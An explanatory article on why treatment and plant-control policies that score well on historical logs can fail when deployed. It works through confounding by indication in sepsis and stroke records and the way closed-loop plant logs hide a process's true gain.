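# Why control policies validated on past data fail in live use

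## What does it mean to test a control policy on past records?

A control policy is a rule that a person or machine uses repeatedly to choose an action based on what they observe. A nurse who adjusts a drug infusion every few minutes follows one, and so does a thermostat. Engineers write many such rules by hand. Researchers also derive them from records of past decisions and then test them on records of the same kind, because trying an unproven rule on patients or in traffic can be expensive or dangerous.

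Retrospective validation judges a policy on past records without letting it act. A prospective test uses new cases as they arrive, whether or not the policy's output affects what people do. A policy can do very well in retrospective validation and then bring no benefit in live use, or do harm. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed policies for treatment, patient messaging and hospital operations and found that retrospective work dominates the field. Zhao warns that a policy's good score on a historical dataset "is not evidence that it will improve care".

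### A drip as the working example

Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have dangerously low blood pressure. Staff use a pump to give them a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The nurse reads the pressure on a monitor, changes the infusion rate based on that reading, waits, and reads the monitor again.

A computer can do the same job. In the 2008 trial *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, Merouani and colleagues connected the monitor to a computer that adjusted the pump every seven minutes. The computer was set to keep mean arterial pressure between 65 and 75 mmHg, and could change the rate by up to 20% in either direction without human oversight.

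The hospital's charts record the pressures, the doses and each patient's outcome. They are an example of logged data, or logs, which are records of situations, actions and outcomes made while someone or something other than the new rule was in charge. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logged actions, in this case the staff's habits and judgement. The target policy is the new rule that a researcher wants to evaluate. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

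The reward is the number that a learning system is trained to maximize. It is a proxy for the outcome people want. For sepsis, it might be +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A policy's value is the average total reward it would produce if it were used to make decisions. Offline reinforcement learning searches for a high-value policy using only logs, with no live trial and error.

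In an open-loop test, a researcher feeds the policy a recording and compares its outputs with the recording, so the policy's actions don't affect the next reading. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the next situation, as it does at the bedside, though the patient may be simulated. The *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes how Rinehart and coworkers ran a vasopressor controller on 250 simulated cases. The controller received a blood pressure reading and set an infusion rate, the simulated patient responded, and the controller adjusted again. Pressure stayed in range 99.5% of the time in stable conditions and 88.6% in variable ones, but these results apply to real patients only to the extent that the simulated patient responds as they do.

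### What a log leaves out

Suppose that one afternoon's log reads as follows, with the target policy's choices written in beside the nurse's. The numbers are invented.

| Time | Pressure | Nurse's action | Pressure 10 minutes later | Target policy's action | Pressure that would have followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 62 | Raise rate 10% | 67 | Raise rate 10% | 67 |
| 14:10 | 67 | No change | 66 | No change | 66 |
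| 14:20 | 66 | No change | 61 | Raise rate 5% | Unknown |
| 14:30 | 61 | Raise rate 20% | 70 | Unknown | Unknown |

Until 14:20 the nurse and the target policy agree, so the log records the outcome of the policy's actions. Once their choices differ, the log records the fall in pressure to 61 that followed the nurse's choice, but not what a 5% increase would have done. By 14:30 the target policy would have received a different pressure reading, so its next action is also unknown.

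The missing entries are counterfactuals, the outcomes of actions that nobody took. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, formalize this by giving every possible sequence of actions its own potential outcome. The log holds only the outcome of the sequence that occurred. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis and allowed 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose every four hours. An average stay lasted 13 such intervals, which gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ possible treatment courses per patient.

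More records cannot show what would have happened to the patient in the table if the nurse had raised the rate by 5%. They can only add other patients, in much the same state, whose nurse did raise it by 5%. All evaluation from logs relies on outcomes from other cases in this way, so it depends on whether those cases were similar enough. A better policy has the same problem because, as Levine and colleagues point out, a learned policy has to act differently from the logged behaviour to do better, so testing it involves "what if" questions.

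### Four tests on past records

Researchers use four kinds of retrospective test, and they measure quite different things.

One test on past records measures how accurately a model predicts an outcome, such as which patients' blood pressure will drop in the next hour. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient whose pressure dropped above a random patient whose pressure did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score describes patients under the care they received. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that using a risk model that ignores treatment implicitly assumes doctors will go on treating patients as before. It cites a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals had treated them intensively, so sending them home because of the forecast would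 have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

Some tests measure how closely a policy agrees with an expert. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) reports the share of moments at which the model's action matches the clinician's. Open-loop tests of self-driving software replay an expert's drive and, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), measure how closely the model imitates it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that such a test cannot measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes, because the recording always returns the car to where the expert was.

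Agreement measures how closely a policy conforms to staff decisions, so a policy that matches the staff 80% of the time gets the same score whether the other 20% of its decisions are improvements or blunders. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, illustrates this with a benchmark on which the language model GPT 4.1 and two clinicians all gave the same answer in 66.2% of examples. Those counts are equally consistent with the model being 66.2% accurate and the clinicians 87.6%, or with the model always being right and the clinicians being right 78.5% of the time.

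*Outcomes where the expert happened to agree.* The researcher sorts past patients by the gap between their actual dose and the policy's recommended dose, then checks whether those with the smallest gap did best. A plot of deaths against the gap is often U-shaped, with its lowest point at zero, which can be mistaken for good evidence for the policy. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues got this U for a learned sepsis policy, but also for a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anybody. For vasopressors, the three policies could not be distinguished by their plots.

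Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small on the scale of the plot, so distance from the recommendation mostly reflected how much drug a patient had received, and therefore how ill the patient was. Gottesman and colleagues advised against judging policies this way, but researchers still do it. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) correlates agreement with mortality, arguing that no provably accurate counterfactual model exists. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) regresses outcomes on disagreement, arguing that estimated rewards cannot fairly compare policies trained on different rewards. Both objections to estimated rewards are reasonable, but neither shows that agreement with the policy causes survival, and a regression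 can adjust only for what the charts contain.

*Estimated reward.* Off-policy evaluation uses logs to estimate the reward the target policy would have earned. Some methods give more weight to logged cases that resemble what the policy would have done. Others fit a simulator to the logs and run the policy in it, which is how *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates mortality. Only this kind of test is meant to estimate the quantity people want to know, and it needs strong assumptions. Running the policy in a fitted simulator is closed-loop in form, but the simulated patient is derived from the same incomplete table. In the 2018 sepsis study, the fitted model gave the learned policy a value so high that it implied no deaths, although 21% of the real cohort had died.

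### When logs can answer the question

Logs can support a sound estimate of a policy's value if three conditions hold.

The first condition is that there is no unrecorded confounder. A confounder influences both the action and the outcome, and so links them even when neither causes the other. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states that in medicine, the data must capture all the information clinicians use to decide on treatment. If a nurse raises the rate because the patient looks grey but doesn't record the patient's colour, the data don't meet this requirement. Namkoong and colleagues consider the condition "almost always violated" when the behaviour policy is unknown. They also show that when hidden factors affect every decision, the resulting error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They find that useful bounds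 on the error are often possible when hidden factors affect only one decision, such as the first antibiotic, and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. No statistical check can establish that the logs contain every confounder, so someone who knows the work has to argue that they do.

The second condition is support. The behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the target policy would take in the same circumstances. In symbols, π_behaviour(a | h) > 0 wherever π_target(a | h) > 0, where h is the recorded history. In practice, it must have taken those actions often enough for a researcher to judge them. Gottesman and colleagues concluded, "We cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." Unlike confounding, researchers can look for a shortage of support in the logs, but the size of the dataset is a poor guide. Zhao notes that millions of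 records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state. Learning algorithms tend to find such gaps. In the 2018 sepsis work, policies often recommended minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and the data included no untreated patients to show that doing nothing was worse.

The third condition is that a given situation and action still lead to the next situation and to the reward in the same way once the policy is in use. A drip can change the patient's pressure, as it is supposed to, without breaking this condition. But if nurses visit less often once a machine runs the pump, the same pressure and dose may lead to a worse outcome than they did in the logs, because a blocked line goes unnoticed for longer. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the usual frameworks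 ignore changes of this kind, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most work still does. The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, as when a hospital adopts a new protocol. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of change, but either kind makes earlier logs out of date.

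Statisticians use other names for much of this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the assumptions of consistency, positivity and sequential ignorability. Positivity is another name for support, and sequential ignorability means that there are no unrecorded confounders. Consistency means that the outcome logged for an action is the one the same action would produce under the target policy. It can fail through simple gaps in the records. Zhao mentions that a chart may record that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether the patient received it.

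### The reward has to measure what people want

A policy can be bad even when all three conditions hold and the estimate is exact, because the estimate covers only the reward someone chose, which may leave out some harms. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) uses the drip as an example: a system rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets may cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

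In trials, automated vasopressor drips have controlled blood pressure better than manual adjustment without clearly improving patients' outcomes. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 215 patients. The controllers used algorithms such as fuzzy logic and predictive rules. In the trials that measured time in the target range, all conducted around surgery, automation raised the share of time in range by about 34 percentage points over manual adjustment. The review found no significant difference in adverse events, and none of the trials that reported length of stay in intensive care found a significant difference in it. The trials were small and mostly lasted a few hours, so they could have missed a real clinical benefit.

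### Predictors that trigger action

Many systems in hospitals and plants leave the choice of action to staff. When an alarm forecasts a drop in blood pressure, the nurse decides what to do, whereas a pump controller sets the dose itself. This difference matters for testing because a predictor can have an excellent AUC and still change nothing if staff already knew, were busy, or had no useful treatment to give. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the policy in force combines the software's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions. Logs from before the alarm existed don't show how staff would respond to it.

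### No benefit, harm and decay

A policy can fail by leaving outcomes no better than they would be without it, or it can do harm by making them worse. Telling these apart requires a comparison group and enough cases. In the drip trials, the pooled risk ratio for major adverse events was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44. That interval is compatible with automation greatly reducing these events or more than tripling them, so the result establishes neither safety nor harm.

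Decay means that a policy works at first and then gets worse. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that a learned policy may not work in the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment shift. A policy's success can also cause decay. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a "prediction paradox", in which using forecasts to guide treatment changes treatment, and so may invalidate forecasts based on the old practice. A single trial at launch will miss this decay, even if it is well run.

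A re-analysis that shows a policy's good score was an artefact, as the U-shaped plots did, is a different kind of finding. It removed a reason to trust the learned policy, but nobody had treated a patient with the policies in those plots, so it didn't show how the learned policy would have affected patients.

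## Why do patient records mislead about what a treatment does?

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. So in hospital records, treatment and death tend to occur together even when the treatment saves lives. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A hospital has 2,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

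| Patients | Got the drug | Deaths with the drug | Did not get it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| 1,000 mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. In the bottom row it seems to raise the rate from 18% to 33%, but only because most of the patients who got it were severely ill. A policy that ignores severity would withhold the drug from everyone, with a predicted death rate of 18%. In live use, 500 severe patients and 100 mild ones would die, or 30% of all patients. Under the doctors, 510 died, or 25.5%. The policy seemed likely to save 150 lives but would instead cause 90 more deaths. Testing it on other records from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the death rate among untreated patients in those records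 would also be 18%.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) distinguishes two quantities. The first is p(y | x, a), the outcome y among patients with recorded features x who received action a. The second is the causal effect of giving action a to all patients with those features, often written p(y | x, do(a)). In the example, the death rate without the drug is 18% by the first measure and 30% by the second.

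Sepsis researchers have run into this problem with real data. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst et al., 2020) points out that in some earlier studies, a "zero-drug" policy had a high estimated value relative to current practice. Researchers used the same estimation methods to justify their learned policies.

### Adjusting for severity

If the charts record severity, an analyst can easily correct the error in the example by comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group, then averaging the groups' death rates, weighted by group size. This gives a death rate of 22.5% if everyone gets the drug and 30% if nobody does.

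Weighting gives the same answer. It counts each patient in inverse proportion to their probability of getting the treatment they got. The 800 severe patients who got the drug count 1.25 times each and the 200 mild ones count five times each, so together they represent 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients. Their weighted deaths are 320 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 450 out of 2,000, or 22.5%.

Neither method works without a record of severity, although a related measurement may help. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a toy dosing simulation in which the best dose depended on a patient's hidden sensitivity to the drug. A policy that used a recorded proxy for sensitivity did better than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew as the confounding strengthened. Anyone using such a proxy in a hospital would have to argue that it is informative, which a researcher can ensure in a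 simulation.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia case that van Geloven and colleagues cite dates from the mid-1990s. A large project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another program on the project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

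Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, and supposed that hospitals admitted patients with asthma at once, possibly to intensive care, and that these patients noticed breathing trouble sooner. If they were right, the low risk depended on care that patients sent home would not have received.

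The researchers caught the flaw before use. They assumed the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew how to repair that one error. But they couldn't inspect the network for similar errors, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

Their caution turned out to be justified. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project and reached an AUC of 0.857. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for the same reason. Caruana warns that deleting such variables doesn't solve the problem. He also notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would still want to include the asthma pattern.

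### When one dose affects the next

In the drug example, doctors made one decision per patient, but with a drip, each dose changes the blood pressure that determines the next dose. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes a similar loop in HIV care before 2016. Doctors started antiretroviral drugs when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, fell below a threshold. The drugs raised the count, which guided later treatment, and the drugs and the count both affected how patients fared. In rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, disability predicts who will get the drug methotrexate and who will survive, and methotrexate reduces disability. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback, and automatic controllers create it in industrial plants too.

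With feedback, the usual adjustment for severity can introduce an error. Suppose doctors toss a coin each morning to decide which of 2,000 patients get a drug. By the afternoon, 200 of the 1,000 patients who got it are severely ill, compared with 600 of the 1,000 who didn't. Whether or not they got the drug, 40% of the severely ill die, as do 5% of the rest. In total, 120 patients die with the drug and 260 without it.

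An analyst who compares patients of equal afternoon severity finds the same rates with and without the drug, 40% in one severity group and 5% in the other, and concludes that the drug does nothing. But the drug works by stopping patients from becoming severely ill, so adjusting for afternoon severity removes its whole benefit from the comparison. Yet if doctors use afternoon severity to choose the afternoon dose, leaving it out confounds the effect of that dose, as in the first table.

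UC Davis' *Chapter 20*, a set of course notes on this kind of feedback, calls the problem over-adjusting for the effect of past treatment. The notes also show how adjustment can create a false association. A patient who is severely ill despite the morning drug may well have another problem, such as an unidentified resistant infection. Among the severely ill, those who got the drug will then tend to have worse hidden problems than those who didn't, so the drug can appear harmful even though a coin toss decided who got it.

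Some methods avoid this by following events in order. One, the parametric g-formula (implemented in the software package *gfoRmula*), estimates how severity responds to treatment and how deaths depend on severity, then combines the two. In the example, 20% of patients who get the drug become severely ill, so the method correctly predicts a death rate of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

Offline reinforcement learning also accounts for the sequence of decisions, so feedback alone doesn't make it fail. But like the g-formula, it needs a record, at every step, of everything that influenced both the doses and the outcome. Namkoong and colleagues showed that without this record, the error can compound from one decision to the next.

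### Checking whether the adjustment worked

If the weights are right, patients who got different treatments should look alike after weighting. In the drug example, each weighted group represented 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients. Epidemiologists call this covariate balance and often check it. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire found that researchers who learn treatment policies from records seldom check it. So they checked it on the usual sepsis problem, which has 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps.

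In held-out patients, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps, or about eight hours. After that, the groups were less alike with weighting than without it. When Spear and colleagues reduced the choice to five fluid doses, the improvement lasted four steps.

They offer two possible explanations for this result. Such studies may be biased, because the charts lack a confounder or because the model of clinicians' choices is wrong, or existing balance checks may not work over long sequences. Either way, they say, nobody can conclude that the existing studies are statistically robust.

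Some of their evidence suggests that the check itself is part of the problem. When they cut the training data to the size of the test set, balance lasted no longer than in the test set, so a shortage of data explains at least part of the failure. The weights also grow very quickly with each decision. If a clinician had a 50% chance of making each recorded choice, a patient with 18 decisions would get a weight of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and could outweigh the rest of the cohort.

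Statisticians usually control such weights by capping or rescaling them. Spear and colleagues showed that balance appeared acceptable throughout the stay under both methods only because of an artefact. Late in a stay, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally again and the adjustment has no effect. Even real balance on every recorded variable wouldn't rule out hidden confounding, because an unrecorded variable, such as how grey a patient looked, could still be badly out of balance.

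### Bounds for a hidden confounder

When a confounder is missing from the records, an analyst can still ask how much damage it could do. In the drug example, an analyst with no data on severity sees death rates of 33% and 18%, a ratio of 1.83. Suppose they assume that any hidden factor is at most four times as common in one treatment group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by at most eight. Those happen to be the right limits for severity in the example. A standard formula then gives the largest possible distortion:

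(4 × 8) / (4 + 8 − 1) = 2.9

Dividing and multiplying 1.83 by 2.9 gives a range from 0.63 to 5.3. This range contains the true ratio of 0.75 (22.5% divided by 30%), but it also includes a fivefold increase in deaths, so the analyst can't tell whether the drug helps or harms.

The analyst has to set the limits from clinical knowledge, because they can't be estimated from the logs. If the analyst had set both limits at two, the range would have been 1.4 to 2.4, which would have looked much more precise but wrongly implied that the drug kills people. A wide range is at least a reason not to act. Steier (2025) argues in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, with quantified confidence, that it improves on existing care.

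The E-value condenses this analysis into one number, the minimum risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away the whole result. For an observed risk ratio RR, it equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which is 3.07 in the drug example. Severity's risk ratios with treatment and outcome both exceed 3.07, so the E-value correctly indicates in this case that a factor like severity could explain away the result. Many researchers take a large E-value as a sign that a result is robust.

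### The stroke registry

A study of stroke treatment shows how a policy can pass this check even though its apparent benefit may come from differences in severity between patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, analysed 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018, drawn from a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the learned policy chose one of six options for preventing clots, some of which included a statin.

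The reward was based mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). Rhee used a separate evaluation method to estimate how much more reward the policy would earn than the physicians did, because the learning algorithm's own estimates were 5 to 131 times larger.

| Reward | Patients | Estimated gain over physicians | p |
|---|---|---|---|
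| Standard three-month reward | 44,894 | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 44,894 | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month score with prognosis removed | 44,894 | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Score and penalty both with prognosis removed | 44,894 | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year score | 35,744 | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year score with prognosis removed | 35,744 | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

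One point on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167 in reward, so even the gain of +0.0101 is only about 6% of a point. But because its p-value was 0.0002, a researcher could easily have reported it as strong evidence of improvement.

To remove prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 features that excluded treatment, then rewarded the policy only when patients did better than predicted. Adjusting the early deterioration penalty in the same way reduced the gain to +0.0025 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to +0.007). When Rhee adjusted only the three-month score, the estimate fell to −0.0065. Prognosis in the three-month score could therefore account for more than the whole apparent gain.

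Analyses without reinforcement learning gave similar results. The apparent benefit of statins shrank by 75% once Rhee removed the effect of prognosis, and by 90% among patients who could realistically have either received a statin or not. The remaining benefit was statistically significant but clinically small. None of the treatments that Rhee compared significantly reduced repeat ischaemic strokes.

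The severity of these strokes was recorded in the charts, and it affected the gain of +0.0101 through the outcome score used as the reward. Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding. The gain had an E-value of 18.37, which suggests that only an extraordinarily strong hidden confounder could explain it, but the E-value covers only confounders outside the records, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

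The E-value is also open to doubt. No standard method turns a difference in policy value into a risk ratio, so Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential. This converts a gain of 6% of a Rankin point into a risk ratio of about 9.4. With a different assumption about the standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 302.

Rhee's explanation doesn't fully explain why the gap between the policy and the physicians shrank. Rhee compared them on the same patients, so subtracting each patient's expected outcome should have shifted both values by the same amount. The smaller gap suggests that the evaluation method hadn't properly separated the effects of severity from those of treatment, even with 421 clinical features. Part of the change may also come from the policy, since Rhee trained a new one for each reward.

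The correction may also have removed too much. Rhee estimates that it could have absorbed up to 27% of a real treatment effect, and allowing for that would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045. The estimate assumes that the prediction used only information from admission, but the paper's appendix implies that the 743 features included discharge scores and length of stay, which treatment in hospital can affect. If so, the correction removed some of the treatment's effect along with the prognosis.

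The study covers one registry, and its only author works for a medical AI company. 98.3% of the features were the same at both decision points, so the study reveals little about long sequences of decisions. Nobody used the policy on patients. The study undermines the evidence that the policy would help, but doesn't show that it would do harm, and the confidence interval includes a small benefit.

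### Variables missing at run time

Sometimes patient records contain a confounder that the live policy can't use. For example, a clinical tool might learn from records that include patients' socioeconomic details but be legally barred from using them in its recommendations. Developers often delete such variables from the records before training so that the training data match the data available to the live policy. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* that this generally biases the estimate of the policy's value.

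Their remedy is to keep the variables for training and evaluation but not let the policy depend on them. If X is the information available live and U is the information found only in the logs, each logged decision gets the weight

π_target(a | X) / π_behaviour(a | X, U)

so the policy in the numerator uses only X, while the model of the clinicians' choices uses everything they knew. For a sequence of decisions, X and U include the history so far, and the weights multiply.

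To see what this fixes, suppose the drug in the example now harms patients with mild cases, raising their death rate from 10% to 15%, but still helps those with severe cases.

| Use of severity data | Resulting policy | Deaths in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted from the logs | Treat nobody | 30% |
| Used in training only | Treat everybody | 27.5% |
| Used in training and live | Treat severe patients only | 25% |

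Keeping severity in the training data removes the bias and saves 2.5 percentage points. No reanalysis of the logs can save the other 2.5 points, because the policy needs each patient's severity as an input to treat only the severely ill.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, with 8,000 patient histories of five decisions each, deleting the variables led to worse policies as confounding increased, and the 95% confidence intervals often missed the true value. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the correction made little difference to the policies' results. Giving the live policy the disease subtype raised its average reward by 6.05 units, while adding a cognitive test score and four biomarkers made almost no difference. A hospital could use such comparisons to decide which measurement to collect before deploying a policy. The method still requires logs of everything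 that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome, so it can't correct for a sign that a nurse noticed but didn't record.

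## What can the records of a controlled plant show about the plant?

Sensors in an industrial plant take readings every few seconds or minutes, and in an automated plant the behaviour policy is often a program that engineers can read line by line. Plant logs therefore seem better than hospital logs. But a plant controller, like a doctor who treats the sickest patients most heavily, acts in response to problems, and often no sensor measures their cause. A good controller also keeps conditions steady, so its logs contain few unusual situations and few unusual actions.

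### How a heater can appear to cool a tank

In an invented chemical plant, a controller keeps a tank near a target temperature. Let y be the number of degrees by which the tank is above its target, and u the heat supplied above the normal amount, so that u is negative when the controller cuts the heat. Let d be the effect of disturbances, such as a delivery of warm feed. Then

y = g·u + d

where g, the gain, is the number of degrees that one extra unit of heat adds. The controller follows the rule

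u = −k·y

and combining the two equations gives

y = d / (1 + g·k) and u = −k·d / (1 + g·k)

Suppose g is 2 and k is 0.5. A disturbance that would put the tank 4 degrees above target without control leaves it 2 degrees above, with the heat 1 unit below normal. A disturbance that would put it 6 degrees below target leaves it 3 degrees below, with the heat 1.5 units above normal. In the logs, the tank is always above target when the heat is below normal, and vice versa.

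An analyst who wants to learn g from these logs might regress y on u, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts temperature from heat. The slope of that line is cov(y, u) / var(u). Because u = −k·y, this becomes

slope = −k·var(y) / (k²·var(y)) = −1/k

The gain has cancelled out, so the analyst gets the same answer whatever g is. The regression has recovered the controller's rule in reverse and shows nothing about the tank. Here the answer is −2, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. Even the size is a coincidence, since a controller with k = 0.25 would have produced −4.

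As with the hospital records, more logs from the same source would not reveal the mistake, because the equation y = −2u fits them perfectly. An engineer who trusted this equation would try to cool a hot tank by adding heat, using the rule u = +0.5·y. Each degree above target would then add half a unit of heat, which adds another degree. If the heat takes effect by the next reading, every disturbance persists in full and the next one adds to it.

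### Adding a test signal

Engineers can get round the problem by adding a random signal of their own, w, to the controller's output, so that u = −k·y + w. The regression slope is then

(g·var(w) − k·var(d)) / (var(w) + k²·var(d))

With g = 2 and k = 0.5 as before, the slope depends on how large the test signal is.

| Variance of test signal ÷ variance of disturbances | Regression estimate of g (true value 2) | Variance of tank temperature, compared with no test signal |
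|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 time |
| 0.1 | −0.86 | 1.4 times |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5 times |
| 10 | 1.90 | 41 times |

A weak signal can make the heater look useless, and a signal strong enough to nearly correct the regression would ruin the product. But engineers who record w have a better option, which is to use it as an instrument. An instrument is a variable that affects the action but has no other connection with the outcome. They divide the covariance of temperature with w by the covariance of heat with w:

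cov(y, w) / cov(u, w) = g = 2

This works at any signal strength because the engineers chose w at random, so it is unrelated to the disturbances. A weaker signal takes longer to give the same precision. If the readings are independent, a test signal with a tenth of the variance needs ten times as many readings.

### Froth and pressure

The statistician George Box gave an example of the same problem in his 1966 article *Use and Abuse of Regression*. An unsuspected impurity in a chemical process makes the mixture froth and also lowers the yield. The operators have a standing instruction to suppress froth by raising the pressure. Pressure has no effect on the yield, but the logs show high pressure alongside low yield, so managers could conclude from a regression that lowering the pressure would raise the yield. If they lowered it, they would get more froth and the same yield.

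Box's operators responded to froth, a visible sign of the disturbance, rather than to the yield, and this was enough to make the regression misleading. The equation would still have forecast yields correctly as long as the operators kept to their instruction. Box concluded that people have to interfere with a system to find out what happens when they do.

### When ordinary logs are enough

In control engineering, system identification means working out how a plant behaves from its inputs and outputs. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, surveyed what engineers can learn while the controller stays on, as safety or production often requires. They show that standard correlation methods return the inverse of the controller's rule, which is the general form of the −1/k result. They credit several earlier groups, including Box and MacGregor,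 with pointing this out.

They also show that other methods can succeed. A prediction-error method starts from a model in which an action affects only later readings, and adjusts the model until its forecasts of the next reading are as accurate as possible. The order of events helps separate the controller's effect on the plant from the plant's effect on the controller.

This can still fail when the controller is very simple. The following numbers adapt one of their examples. A tank keeps 0.9 of its temperature deviation, y, from one reading to the next, and each unit of heat, u, adds 0.5 degrees by the next reading. The controller applies u = −0.8·y. Apart from new disturbances, the next deviation is therefore 0.9·y − 0.4·y, or 0.5·y. Two wrong models also forecast 0.5·y.

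| Model | Share carried over | Effect of one unit of heat | Forecast when k = 0.8 | Forecast when k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.5·y | 0.7·y |
| Heat does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5·y | 0.5·y |
| Heat cools the tank | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5·y | 0.3·y |

The engineers can't distinguish these models using logs from the first controller, however many logs they have, even if they know the value of k. If they run the controller at k = 0.4 for part of the time, the models' forecasts differ, and only the true model fits both periods. They could also rule out all but one model if they knew from the tank's physics that it retains 0.9 of a deviation.

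*Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which engineers can identify a plant without a test signal when its controller is fixed, linear and adds no random variation of its own. To check conditions of this kind, engineers need to know the plant's order, which is roughly the number of past readings that its next reading depends on. They have to know the order in advance because, as Gustavsson and colleagues show, the same logs can't confirm it afterwards.

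When there is a limit on how much a plant's output may vary, an experiment with the controller on can give more accurate estimates than one with it off, as Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975) found in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*. This is plausibly because the controller counteracts some of the disturbances, which leaves room for a larger test signal. The finding is for linear systems, and most large plants are only roughly linear, over a narrow range of conditions.

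### A week of logs against three hours of experiment

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) tested the value of deliberate variation on a working server floor at Google. Dozens of air-handling units cooled the floor, each with a fan and a water valve. The existing controllers ran each unit separately and kept its outgoing air a fixed number of degrees warmer than its incoming water.

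Lazic and colleagues had plenty of logs from these controllers but judged the logs unsuitable for learning how the floor worked. Air and water temperature were strongly related in the logs because the controllers enforced that relation. A model could learn the relation and miss the effect of the fans and valves, which is the same mistake as in the tank example, on a larger scale. Because temperatures barely moved, a model could also make accurate predictions by always predicting no change.

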